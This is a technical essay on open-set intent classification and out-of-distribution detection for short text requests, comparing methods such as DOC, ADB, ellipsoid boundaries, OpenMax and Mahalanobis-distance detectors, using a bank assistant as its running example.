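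DOC's thresholds don't reduce open space risk in Scheirer's sense, although Shu and colleagues say they do. A threshold of 0.82 on a sigmoid is the same as a threshold of about 1.5 on the logit. It moves the plane closer to the training documents but leaves the far side open, because DOC accepts a document however high its logit is. By the volume ratio, DOC is about as risky as an ordinary linear classifier, yet it beat cbsSVM, which uses closed regions, in every setting with unknown classes. cbsSVM used word counts and DOC used neural features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closed regions, but it shows that a method can reject unknown text well without them.

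### Learning a radius for each intent

*Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) again bounds each class with a ball, this time for short requests. The method, ADB, starts from BERT, a text encoder from 2018, and fine-tunes it on the known intents with an ordinary softmax loss. For each intent, it then averages the feature vectors to get a centre c and learns a radius Δ. ADB assigns a request to the intent with the nearest centre if the request lies within that intent's radius. Otherwise, it rejects the request.

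The loss that sets the radius has one part for training requests outside the ball and one for those inside it:

- outside, the loss is ‖z − c‖ − Δ, which makes the ball grow;
- inside, it is Δ − ‖z − c‖, which makes the ball shrink.

Here z is the feature vector of the request. The two parts of the loss add up to the absolute difference between distance and radius. The average of this difference is smallest when the radius is the median distance, which leaves as many training requests inside the ball as outside. If five training requests lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best radius is 3. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a balance between empirical risk and open space risk, but the loss has no term for open space or for other intents.

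A ball whose radius is the median distance from its centre would reject half of the intent's own requests. With a recall of one half, F1 can't exceed 0.67, yet ADB averaged an F1 of 0.886 on the known intents in one test. The trained balls must therefore cover far more than half of the test requests from known intents. One possible reason is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This scatters the training vectors away from their centre, so a radius set at the median training distance would cover more than half of the requests once dropout is off.

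The tests used three collections: the 150 intents of Larson and colleagues, BANKING's 77 intents from bank customers, and Stack Overflow question titles in 20 categories. Each was tested with 25%, 50% and 75% of its classes known, and ADB had the highest macro-F1 in all nine settings. With 25% of Larson's intents known, ADB scored 0.772, compared with 0.664 for DOC and 0.620 for OpenMax, all on the same BERT encoder.

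The lead over DOC shrank when the group ran the methods again on a common software platform. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, report these F1 scores for the unknown class, with softmax confidence thresholded at 0.5:

| Collection | Known classes | Training requests per class | Softmax confidence | OpenMax | DOC | ADB |
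|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 5 | 600 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Stack Overflow | 15 | 600 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| BANKING | about 19 | 117 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| BANKING | about 58 | 117 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Larson's intents | about 38 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Larson's intents | about 112 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In the 2020 paper, DOC scored 0.17 on Stack Overflow with 15 known classes, compared with 0.65 here. OpenMax's scores changed by only a few points. DOC's results evidently depend heavily on its implementation, so a ranking from a single paper should carry little weight.

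On Larson's intents, ADB, which uses closed balls, scores only about one point higher than DOC, which uses open half-spaces. On Stack Overflow with five known classes, the difference is 28 points. The closed regions may explain that larger gap, but ADB also measures distance in a 768-dimensional feature space, while DOC uses only the final scores. Neither paper compares closed and open regions on the same vectors.

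The size of the region strongly affects results. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the learned radii up or down, results usually got worse, although radii 25% larger did slightly better with 75% of intents known. Their 2022 paper also introduced DA-ADB, which trains the encoder with more emphasis on requests that lie almost as close to a second centre as to the nearest one. It raised the unknown-class F1 by one or two points over plain ADB.

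### Is an intent shaped like a ball?

A single ball suits an intent whose vectors spread equally in every direction. Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, tested part of this assumption on vectors from a fine-tuned encoder. They took 50 requests from each intent and tested each dimension of the vectors for normality. On Larson's intents, 57% of the dimensions passed. With a smaller training set for the same intents, 36% passed, and on Stack Overflow, 21% passed.

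Later work often misreports these figures. The main text of the paper says that 57% of the intents follow a Gaussian distribution, and *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary*, by Li, Ouyang and colleagues, repeats this. The appendix, however, describes a count of dimensions, averaged over intents, that includes only the half of the dimensions with the best test results. The fit is therefore worse than the number suggests, but a ball can be useful without a Gaussian fit because a developer can set its radius directly from the training distances.

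Zhou and colleagues also argue that an unknown intent can lie inside the region of a known one. Training usually pulls all requests of an intent towards a single point, which would draw in such unknown requests too. Their method pulls each request only towards its nearest neighbours of the same intent, then rejects requests in sparse areas. Li, Ouyang and colleagues keep the balls but give each intent several smaller ones. In the bank's assistant, "report lost card" might have one ball for theft and another for cards left in a taxi.

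Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, stretch the ball instead. Their method accepts a vector z for an intent if

‖A(z − c)‖ ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the average distance of the intent's training requests from the centre c, and A is a matrix that the method learns. With A equal to the identity matrix, this is a ball. If A doubles one coordinate, the region becomes half as wide in that direction.

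Two losses shape the matrix. The expansion loss is ‖A(z − c)‖ − Δ for a training request outside the ellipsoid and zero for one inside. The contraction loss uses artificial unknown requests, each a weighted mixture of the vectors of three requests from different known intents. The weights are random, and usually one of them dominates, so most mixtures lie close to one known intent. For a mixture at stretched distance r from the centre, the loss is

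- Δ − r + β if r is less than Δ, and
- β × exp(Δ − r) otherwise,

with β = 0.5. With Δ = 1, a mixture at 0.6 costs 0.9, one on the boundary costs 0.5 and one at 2 costs 0.18. Mixtures just outside the boundary therefore still push it inwards. This is a direct assumption about the unknown, namely that it lies near and between the known intents.

Zou and colleagues reran the older methods with BERT on the same platform. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the three shares of known classes.

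| Method | BANKING | Larson's intents | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.676 | 0.712 | 0.589 |
| OpenMax | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.650 |
| DOC | 0.764 | 0.821 | 0.630 |
| One ball per intent (ADB) | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.837 |
| Several balls per intent | 0.699 | 0.731 | 0.775 |
| Nearest neighbours (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.802 | 0.839 | 0.831 |
| Ellipsoids | 0.828 | 0.878 | 0.865 |

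Methods that don't assume each intent forms one round cluster gained little. The nearest-neighbour method did about as well as single balls, and several balls per intent did worse. Ellipsoids did best, but only part of their lead comes from their shape. Zou and colleagues also tested plain balls, setting each radius to cover a fixed share of the intent's training requests. On Larson's intents, with 25%, 50% and 75% of intents known, the best plain balls scored 0.832, 0.866 and 0.893, and the ellipsoids scored 0.845, 0.886 and 0.902. The best coverage was 97.5% with 25% of intents known and 100% with 50% or 75% known, so choosing it in advance would require some idea of how many requests are unknown.

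The contraction loss matters more than the shape. When Zou and colleagues trained the ellipsoids with ADB's loss, macro-F1 with 25% of intents known fell from 0.845 to 0.374. They attribute the drop to a lack of information about other intents. Another likely reason is that each ellipsoid has a 768 × 768 matrix, about 590,000 numbers, while Larson's data contain 100 training requests per intent. A matrix that large can probably place every training request exactly on the ellipsoid's surface, which would bring ADB's loss to zero and leave new requests to fall inside or outside by chance.

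### Why OpenMax fell behind

Three groups have compared OpenMax with other text classifiers on shared data. DOC or ball-shaped regions beat it in most settings, though it usually improved on softmax confidence. The main exception was the same in every run. With about 112 of Larson's intents known, OpenMax had a lower macro-F1 than softmax confidence (0.746 versus 0.843 in the ellipsoid paper). In the 2022 results, the loss was on supported requests. OpenMax had an F1 of 0.71 on known intents, compared with 0.84 for softmax, but was still better on unknown ones.

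One common explanation is the small number of examples per intent. A tail of 20 examples was 1.6% of a class in the ImageNet example, but it is 20% of the training requests for one of Larson's intents. A Weibull distribution fitted to a fifth of a class describes its ordinary members as much as its extremes. Zhang and colleagues (2020) add that OpenMax's class centres are less reliable with few examples. In their experiments, accuracy fell sharply when they removed training data.

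The comparisons fit this explanation poorly. Stack Overflow has 600 training titles per category, so a tail of 20 is about 3%, but OpenMax did worst there. A tail that is too large makes OpenMax reject too much, but on Stack Overflow with five known categories, an accuracy of 0.39 and an unknown-class F1 of 0.35 imply that it rejected only about a fifth of the unknown titles. BANKING has about as few requests per intent as Larson's data but shows no loss on known intents. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with less training data in 2022, they reported that OpenMax and other probability-based methods often improved, and they called OpenMax's results unstable.

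The length of the activation vector is a better candidate explanation. The vector has one number per known class, which means 1,000 on ImageNet but only 5 in the smallest test on Stack Overflow. OpenMax rejects an input whose pattern of scores across related classes is unusual, and five unrelated categories leave little room for a pattern. Its default settings also revise the ten highest scores, so they don't fit a test with five classes. In the 2022 results, the gap between ADB and OpenMax on the unknown class is 0.56 with 5 known classes, 0.37 with about 19 and 0.10 with about 112. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the trend isn't perfectly regular and the share of unknown requests changes along with the number of known classes. The trend is also consistent with the flaw in OpenMax's weights when scores are negative, which should do more harm when there are only a few classes.

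Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer a broader explanation, that open-set methods from computer vision may not work well on "discrete text data". Text does consist of separate words, and a small change of wording can reverse its meaning. They also report that ARPL, a vision method, collapsed when they applied it directly. It recovered when they first trained the encoder on the known intents, and then had a higher average macro-F1 than OpenMax on all three collections. However, both methods work on the encoder's output, which is a vector of continuous numbers for text as well as images. In *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view. Writing about methods that train on sample outliers, they expect many vision techniques to transfer easily once a language encoder replaces the image encoder.

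None of these studies varies the tail size on text or fits a Weibull to the distances that ADB uses. Zou and colleagues came closest to testing whether a tail model is needed when they tried plain balls. The radius that covers 97.5% of 100 training requests is the distance to the 97th nearest one. This method uses the outermost examples without fitting a distribution, and it scored 0.832 in the setting where ADB scored 0.792 and OpenMax 0.649. Setting each class's limit from its outermost examples therefore works on text, but the Weibull curve has no measured advantage there.

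It is less clear that each intent needs its own limit. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) combine the vectors of two encoders in *DROID* and apply one threshold to all intents. They report macro-F1 gains of 8% to 20% over recent methods on out-of-scope requests. But they also train an extra class on mixtures of known intents and on general questions from another dataset, so the gains may come from these added examples or the second encoder.

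### Newer encoders

The most recent of these OpenMax results, from the ellipsoid paper, uses BERT. Zou and colleagues also tried a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but only with their own boundaries and with prompts. On BANKING with a quarter of the intents known, ellipsoids around Llama 3's unmodified vectors had a macro-F1 of 0.248. Fine-tuning on the known intents raised the score to 0.738, below the 0.778 that ellipsoids reached with the much smaller BERT.

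Prompting the same model with the list of intents worked worse. Its accuracy was 0.236 when about a quarter of the requests were known, so it must have rejected very few of the unknown ones. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy only to 0.260, perhaps because the training data contained no request for which "unknown" was the right answer. The model is small by current standards, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected most out-of-scope requests when given only a list of intent names. The more important result for bounded regions is the increase from 0.248 to 0.738. The boundary had the same shape in both cases, and the improvement came from training the encoder on the supported intents.

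## Does distance between sentence vectors measure difference in meaning?

Bounded regions worked much better around Llama 3's vectors after fine-tuning, even though the regions kept the same shape. A boundary can reject an unknown request only if the encoder places that request outside it. Thresholds on softmax confidence or the maximum logit also depend on the encoder, because they reject a request only if its vector produces a low score for every supported intent. Both approaches assume that requests with different meanings get clearly different vectors. Li and colleagues showed that image classifiers can violate this assumption, and there are further reasons to doubt it for text.

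### How a request differs from a photograph

Images vary continuously, so ODIN can shift every pixel slightly without changing what a photograph shows. The smallest change to a sentence adds, removes or replaces part of a word, and it can leave the meaning alone or reverse it. "Freeze my card" means the same as "block my card", while "unblock my card" means the opposite. Lang and colleagues list the discreteness of text among the main differences between detection in text and in images. They also note that many language systems produce whole sequences, such as translations, in which an early error can spread, and that a conversation has earlier turns, while most vision models take a single image.

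Requests are also short, so a weak signal that is obvious in an article can easily disappear in a request. As an invented example, suppose a detector averages a measure of unfamiliarity over the words of a text. The measure has a standard deviation of 3 from word to word and is 0.5 higher on average in unknown texts than in known ones. If the words vary independently, the average separates known from unknown texts with an AUROC of about 0.98 when the texts have 300 words, but only about 0.60 when they have five.

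The encoder's pretraining text also covers most unsupported subjects, so there is no reason to expect a question about the weather to get a more unusual vector than a request to block a card.

### On vectors of length 1, every region is bounded

Many sentence encoders rescale their vectors to length 1, so only the direction matters. Jafarzadeh and colleagues noted that one can then claim a bounded open space risk for practically any algorithm. Their remark leads to a stronger argument, based on geometry rather than experiments, that the contrast between open and closed regions disappears for such vectors.

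If z and c both have length 1, then

‖z − c‖² = 2 − 2 z·c.

A ball of radius 0.5 around an intent's centre c therefore contains exactly the requests whose cosine similarity to c is above 0.875. A linear classifier with weights c and a threshold of 0.875 accepts the same requests. Any plane that cuts the sphere of unit vectors cuts off a cap, and every cap is a ball around some centre. On unit vectors, the closed balls of ADB and the open half-spaces of DOC would be the same kind of region.

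The regions can still differ in size, but volume is a poor guide to which size is right. In 768 dimensions, a cap that accepts every vector with a cosine above 0.2 to its centre covers roughly one hundred-millionth of the sphere, which looks extremely cautious by Scheirer's standard. Yet sentence vectors can occupy an even smaller part of the sphere. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) used an unmodified RoBERTa encoder to embed posts from 20 newsgroups, on subjects from motorcycles to space. The posts were on average only about 4 degrees from the centres of their groups, and the centres were about 1.5 degrees apart. The cap extends 78 degrees from its centre, so it could easily contain all of these posts.

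The argument doesn't cover encoders whose vectors can have any length. Rescaling those vectors to a fixed length discards useful information, because Vaze and colleagues found that the length of an image's feature vector was a good rejection score by itself. BERT and RoBERTa are an intermediate case because they end with a normalization step that limits the length of their vectors without fixing it exactly. A classifier with no threshold still divides the whole sphere among its intents. But once a developer sets a threshold, a guarantee that each region is bounded no longer distinguishes good methods from bad ones, and how well a method works depends on where the encoder puts the unknown requests.

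### Changes of source and changes of class

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested whether pretraining helps classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of text. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews, then used softmax confidence to separate reviews from five other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts and image captions. Models without pretrained transformers, such as those based on word counts or averages of word vectors, did about as well as guessing or worse. To catch 95% of the newsgroup posts, these models had to flag nearly all the reviews too. Every pretrained transformer did better than chance, though Hendrycks and colleagues call the results "far from perfect".

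They reject greater accuracy as the explanation, which fits poorly with the correlation Vaze and colleagues found for images. The amount of pretraining text doesn't fully explain the result either, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens and the older GloVe word vectors from about 840 billion. They suggest that the diversity of the text and the pretraining method both matter.

The unknown texts in this test came from other tasks. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* criticizes such tests because users rarely send a system input meant for a different task. It compares softmax confidence from a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier with perplexity from a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on the known texts. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text's tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

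Perplexity depends on everything in the text, but an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't depend on style if style varies independently of the class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a text is proportional to the probability of the text given the class, times the frequency of the class. Style that is independent of the class multiplies this product by the same factor for every class, so it cancels out. The AUROC results are mostly consistent with this difference.

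| Known texts | Unknown texts | Softmax confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, 36 other classes | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 4 classes | Encyclopedia entries, 10 other classes | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews, same two classes | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| Sentence pairs from SNLI | Sentence pairs from MNLI, same three classes | 0.756 | 0.967 |

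Perplexity performs very well in the lower half of the table, but that performance would be undesirable in an assistant. The film-review classifier labeled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews, so a detector that flagged the business reviews would have rejected inputs that the classifier handled well. A bank that used perplexity would probably make the same mistake with "yo my plastic's vanished".

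Length also affects perplexity. When passages from another source were added to film reviews, perplexity detected the change better as the passages grew from 25 to 200 words. Using the probability of the whole text instead of a per-word average doesn't help, because that probability shrinks with every extra word and mostly reflects length.

### What fine-tuning does to the vectors

Uppaal and colleagues obtained the strongest detection results for text with an encoder they had not fine-tuned. They measured how far a new text's RoBERTa vector was from those of the known texts, using either the nearest-neighbour score or the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the known classes.

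| Known texts | Unknown texts | Unmodified | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Requests collected by Larson and colleagues | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | News | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews, same two classes | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News, some classes | News, other classes | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The unmodified encoder separates texts from different collections almost perfectly but barely separates classes within one collection. Uppaal and colleagues explain that each collection forms one tight cluster of vectors, so a text from another collection stands out, but classes from the same collection lie together. Fine-tuning splits the cluster by class, and texts from other collections then fall into the gaps between classes, where they are harder to detect.

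The film review result is further evidence against using the unmodified encoder as a filter for an assistant, because the encoder rejected reviews that differed only in length and source. The newsgroup posts are also far longer than the requests in the first row, so the encoder could have separated them by length or format without representing what anyone was asking for. A bank's supported and unsupported requests come from the same customers through the same text box. The last row is the closest comparison to that situation, and even the fine-tuned encoder accepted almost half of the unknown texts there.

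Compromises between the two encoders worked only partly. Training just the final layer on top of the unmodified encoder gave 61% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while training the whole network gave 86% after 10. Stopping training early kept more of the original layout. In one test with newsgroup posts, AUROC was 0.955 after one pass and 0.919 after ten.

For requests, the evidence favors fine-tuning. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors on Larson's 150 intents, treating the out-of-scope requests as the unknown.

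| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, softmax confidence | 0.915 | 43.9% |
| Convolutional network, softmax confidence | 0.941 | 24.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, softmax confidence | 0.971 | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 7.3% |

The same combination of RoBERTa and Mahalanobis distance also did best on two other collections of requests, while Euclidean distance did far worse. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the fine-tuned vectors. The 150 intent centres were almost exactly at right angles, and their lengths varied by only about 1%. This is close to neural collapse, in which each pair of the 150 centres would have a cosine of −1/149. Requests from known intents lay close to their centres, with an average cosine of 0.96, so they occupied about 150 of the encoder's several hundred dimensions. Out-of-scope requests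 had noticeable components in the remaining dimensions.

The Mahalanobis distance magnifies such components because the known requests hardly vary in those directions, but the softmax probabilities do not change when a vector moves in directions that the final layer ignores. This may explain why the distance score beat the classifier's own confidence. Podolskiy and colleagues also measured the distance from a single mean for all known requests, without using the intents, and got similar results. The detector therefore seems to test whether a request leaves the space that the known requests share, and its distance from any particular intent seems to matter little.

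That test fails for unknown requests that stay in the shared space. The collection includes an intent for sending text messages, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message". It also accepted a question about actress Jennifer Aniston's age, because one supported intent covers questions about the assistant's age. Podolskiy and colleagues call semantically similar requests the greatest challenge, for example when an assistant supports only one of two related actions. The score of 0.915 for word counts suggests that such cases are rare in Larson's data. A classifier that represents neither word order nor meaning can rank most of the out-of-scope requests correctly, so a high score on this collection is weak evidence that an encoder distinguishes meanings.

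Larger language models arrange sentence vectors differently, but that may not solve this problem. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) studied LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the finding that such models spread their vectors evenly in all directions, while older models crowd them into a narrow cone. A wider spread makes simple distances more useful, but Llama 3's unmodified vectors still gave poor results on banking requests, which shows that the spread doesn't by itself separate the intents.

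### Comparing two language models

A likelihood ratio avoids sentence vectors altogether. The ideal score compares how probable a request is among unknown inputs with how probable it is among known ones, and a language model fine-tuned on supported requests supplies only the second of these. Andi Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the original model, before fine-tuning, for the missing part. The score is

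log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x),

and a high value suggests a known input. The researchers reason that the base model already has knowledge of unknown inputs from its huge training set, and that fine-tuning then teaches the model how the known ones differ. They report that the ratio worked on near and far unknowns, on spam and on questions outside a specialized model's subject.

Invented log-probabilities for four requests to the bank show what the ratio can and cannot correct.

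| Request | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my card's gone" | −16 | −8 | +8 |
| "yo my plastic's vanished" | −38 | −34 | +4 |
| "what's the weather" | −9 | −15 | −6 |
| "unblock my card" | −16 | −11 | +5 |

The fine-tuned model alone would give the slang report of a lost card the lowest probability of the four requests. The base model gives it a probability almost as low, so the ratio cancels most of the effect of unusual wording and correctly ranks the slang report above the question about the weather. But "Unblock my card" still ranks too high for any threshold on the ratio to reject it while accepting the slang report. Fine-tuning might lower the log-probability of "unblock" by 1 and raise that of "my card" by 6, for a total score of 5.

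An earlier version of the method did less well on requests. Podolskiy and colleagues tested a ratio between two small language models, one trained on the supported requests and the other on the same requests with random words mixed in. Its AUROC on Larson's data was 0.914, about the same as for word counts. They suspect that the second model still learned much of the meaning of the requests despite the noise. A large pretrained base model should not have this problem, but Ganguly and colleagues object that running every input through two models takes a lot of compute, and that the method assumes the base model covers every kind of anomaly.

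### Newer detectors and longer texts

Two detectors from 2026 have large reported improvements, but their tests provide little evidence about short requests because most of the unknown texts differ from the known ones in source as well as in meaning.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in the common practice of averaging all of a text's token vectors. In its example, every known text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unknown text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so the distance between them cannot separate the two groups. The paper's detector learns a set of directions from the known texts. For each direction, it takes a weighted average that favors the tokens pointing most strongly that way, then compares it with the same weighted average over the whole training collection. If every token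 gets equal weight and there are as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

They tested it on a model that summarizes news articles from the BBC. The unknown inputs were articles from other publishers, posts from the discussion site Reddit and chat dialogues. Average FPR95 fell from 27.8% with the best earlier method to 4.7%, and for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* it fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. The gains were much smaller for a model that translates English into French, where the unknown texts included legal, medical and religious writing as well as other news. With vectors of the input text, FPR95 fell from 80.3% to 75.3%. The paper's headline figures for translation, a fall from 77.1% to 70.4%, are for vectors of the output text, which the model has to generate first.

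Neither model has classes, so these are tests of changes in source and subject. A news article is also perhaps a hundred times longer than a request, and averaging hides less in a short text because each word has a larger share of the total. A score that gives most weight to the most informative tokens could still help with "unblock my card", where the difference is in one word, but Hofmann and colleagues did not test requests of this kind.

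Ganguly and colleagues treat harmful prompts as the unknown and model only safe ones. They encode about 40,000 ordinary prompts with three sentence encoders and rescale the vectors to length 1. For each new prompt, they compute four numbers per encoder that describe the prompt's neighbourhood, such as how many safe prompts have it among their nearest neighbours. They then combine the twelve numbers into one score, using a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM fitted to the same numbers for safe prompts. In one test, the SVM version wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of a collection of offensive posts. DuoGuard, a specialized safety model, wrongly flagged 75.2%, and OpenMax, applied to one encoder's vectors, wrongly flagged 99.8%.

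The gap is probably this large partly because the texts come from different sources. The safe prompts are instructions written for a chatbot and the offensive texts come from social media, so they differ in style as well as in harm. The tests in other languages have a similar weakness. The reference prompts are in English, and the safe prompts in each test come from the same collection, so a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would score well. English and Japanese prompts got nearly equal scores on one of these benchmarks, which suggests that the detector didn't depend on the language, but the test doesn't show whether it would accept a harmless question in Japanese.

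Results were much worse when the texts were more alike. On XSTest, whose harmful prompts are mostly short, plainly worded questions, the AUROC was 0.58 for the SVM version and 0.68 for the mixture, below most of the specialized safety models. Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate pairs of chatbot responses, one preferred by human raters and one rejected, which can differ by a single word. The cosine similarity between the paired responses was above 0.95, and every method did about as well as guessing. The researchers attribute this to the data, because many of the preferred responses also contain profanity. That is a fair explanation of this test, but requests with different intents at a bank can be just as similar even when the data has no faults.

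### "Block" and "unblock"

A sentence's vector can move very little when its meaning is reversed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding, which differ only in that funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other. The SONAR encoder gives them a cosine similarity of 0.96. When the researchers negated one of the sentences, the similarity was 0.98. This is partly because each sentence has about 40 words, and a negation should change the vector more in a three-word request.

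Opposites also get similar vectors when they stand alone. Encoders learn a word's meaning from its contexts, and opposites appear in the same ones. People write about blocking and unblocking cards, accounts and phone numbers in almost identical sentences. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes a large Turkish synonym dictionary, reports that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can appear as similar as true synonyms, and cites evidence that the problem persists in transformer encoders. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) states that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and ignores negation. Seven of the eight task types in MTEB, a widely used benchmark for sentence encoders, rely on this kind of similarity, so an encoder can do well there without separating a sentence from its opposite.

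A vector may encode a difference in meaning that distance barely reflects. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) tested the text encoders of models that match images to text, using phrases as short as a request. Adding "not" to the name of a concept changed its vector by 31% of the vector's length. For vectors of length 1, the cosine between a phrase and its negation is then about 0.95. But the change pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the changes, and "not a" had a clearer effect than "without a" or "no". The paper concludes that these encoders do represent negation and that the failure comes from how systems compare the vectors. Cosine similarity adds up hundreds of dimensions, so a consistent change along one direction has little effect on the total.

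A score that weights directions differently could do better. If the supported requests hardly varied along the direction that separates "block" from "unblock", the Mahalanobis distance would give extra weight to differences along it. However, fine-tuning on the bank's three intents does not train the encoder to preserve that direction, since none of them requires telling the two words apart.

One advantage of text is that it consists of separate words, so developers can edit known requests to teach a model to separate similarly worded requests with different meanings. Lang and colleagues describe several methods that replace or mask the words most closely tied to an intent and train on the results as artificial unknowns. They report that such edits yield good examples if carefully filtered, whereas adding noise to the pixels of images has worked less well. For a bank, the filter would have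 to keep "unblock my card" as an unknown and discard "freeze my card", which is still a supported request. Training on the edited requests assumes that unknown requests resemble known ones with a word changed. This is reasonable for "unblock my card", but the edits would not produce "can my son get a card" unless someone thought of it.

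## Ambiguous requests, several requests at once, and new combinations

Almost every method so far assigns each request either one supported intent or "unknown", as in the K + 1 labels of Lang and colleagues. The assumption goes back to the 2013 formalization by Scheirer and colleagues, who suppose that a sample is "either positive or negative, but not both". This also excludes nested classes. They define a class's region as the inputs for which that class is the most likely label.

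Three requests to the bank's assistant strain these assumptions in different ways:

- **"It's not working"** fits the probability model, because different customers can mean different things by the same words. But the region assigns the sentence to the most likely intent and ignores the others.
- **"Block my card and send the money to my wife"** doesn't fit the model at all, because it is a positive example of two intents.
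- **"Can my son get a card"** breaks the rule against nesting if the bank handles replacement cards under "report lost card". Getting a card is then partly inside a known class and partly outside it.

### Three requests under three rules

As an invented example, suppose the mean activation vectors of "report lost card", "block card" and "transfer money" are (8, 3, 1), (3, 8, 1) and (2, 2, 8). The bounded-region method accepts a request within a distance of 3 of a mean. OpenMax revises all three scores and uses the same Weibull curve for each intent, F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − 1)/2)²).

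| Request | Logits | Softmax | Nearest mean | OpenMax | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's not working" | 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 | Report lost card, 0.40 | 4.8 away, reject | Unknown, 0.47 | A question |
| "Block my card and send the money to my wife" | 1.0, 5.6, 5.4 | Block card, 0.55 | 4.6 away, reject | Unknown, 0.82 | Both actions |
| "Can my son get a card" | 6.6, 3.6, 1.8 | Report lost card, 0.95 | 1.7 away, accept | Report lost card, 0.95 | A refusal |

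With a softmax threshold of 0.8, all three rules get every request wrong. They reject the two that the bank could help with and accept the one it doesn't support.

With a different encoder, "block my card" might dominate the second request. If the logits were (2, 8, 2), all three rules would accept it as "block card" and drop the transfer. Larger regions don't help either. With a radius of 5.5, "it's not working" falls inside all three balls and the double request falls inside two. The overlap doesn't show whether the customer means one of the intents or wants all of them, and a method that picks the nearest centre performs only one action.

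### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A low softmax confidence can mean that a request fits several intents or that it fits none. Li and colleagues made this criticism of image classifiers, and an older line of work explains the problem by separating uncertainty due to ambiguity in known inputs from uncertainty due to unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that predictive entropy can be high in both cases, so it is a good measure of one kind of uncertainty only if the other is known to be low.

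Comparing several classifiers can sometimes distinguish ambiguity from a lack of training data. Suppose two classifiers both give a request probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two intents. Their average is the same as if one had given 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1, so its entropy is 0.69 in both cases. But the classifiers agree in the first case, which suggests ambiguity, and disagree in the second, which suggests too little training data. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the two kinds of uncertainty are strongly correlated in many practical settings, so they are often very difficult to separate. Classifiers can also agree on the wrong label for an unfamiliar request.

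Another option is to measure ambiguity with softmax and unfamiliarity with distance. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) supports this in principle, since a softmax layer can learn intermediate probabilities where classes overlap but doesn't lower its confidence far from the training data. In the worked example, however, "it's not working" has both low confidence and a large distance. Developers who collect training requests one intent at a time will probably gather few that fit several intents, so ambiguous requests will often be unfamiliar too.

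The distinction matters for an assistant because an assistant can ask the customer a question. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for deciding when to ask, and one of its test collections comes from a Dutch bank. The method again uses conformal prediction, and it measures how unusual a request would be for an intent as one minus that intent's softmax probability. It keeps every intent that scores below a cut-off chosen to cover, say, 95% of held-out requests. If one intent remains, the assistant acts on it. If a few remain, it asks the customer to choose, and if too many remain, it asks the customer to rephrase or hands over to a person.

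With a cut-off of 0.75, the method keeps every intent with a probability of at least 0.25. It would keep all three intents for "it's not working" and ask a sensible question. For the double request, it would keep "block card" and "transfer money" and ask the customer to choose between two things they want. For "can my son get a card", it would keep only "report lost card" and act on it. The guarantee that the set usually contains the true intent does not cover this request, because its true intent isn't on the list.

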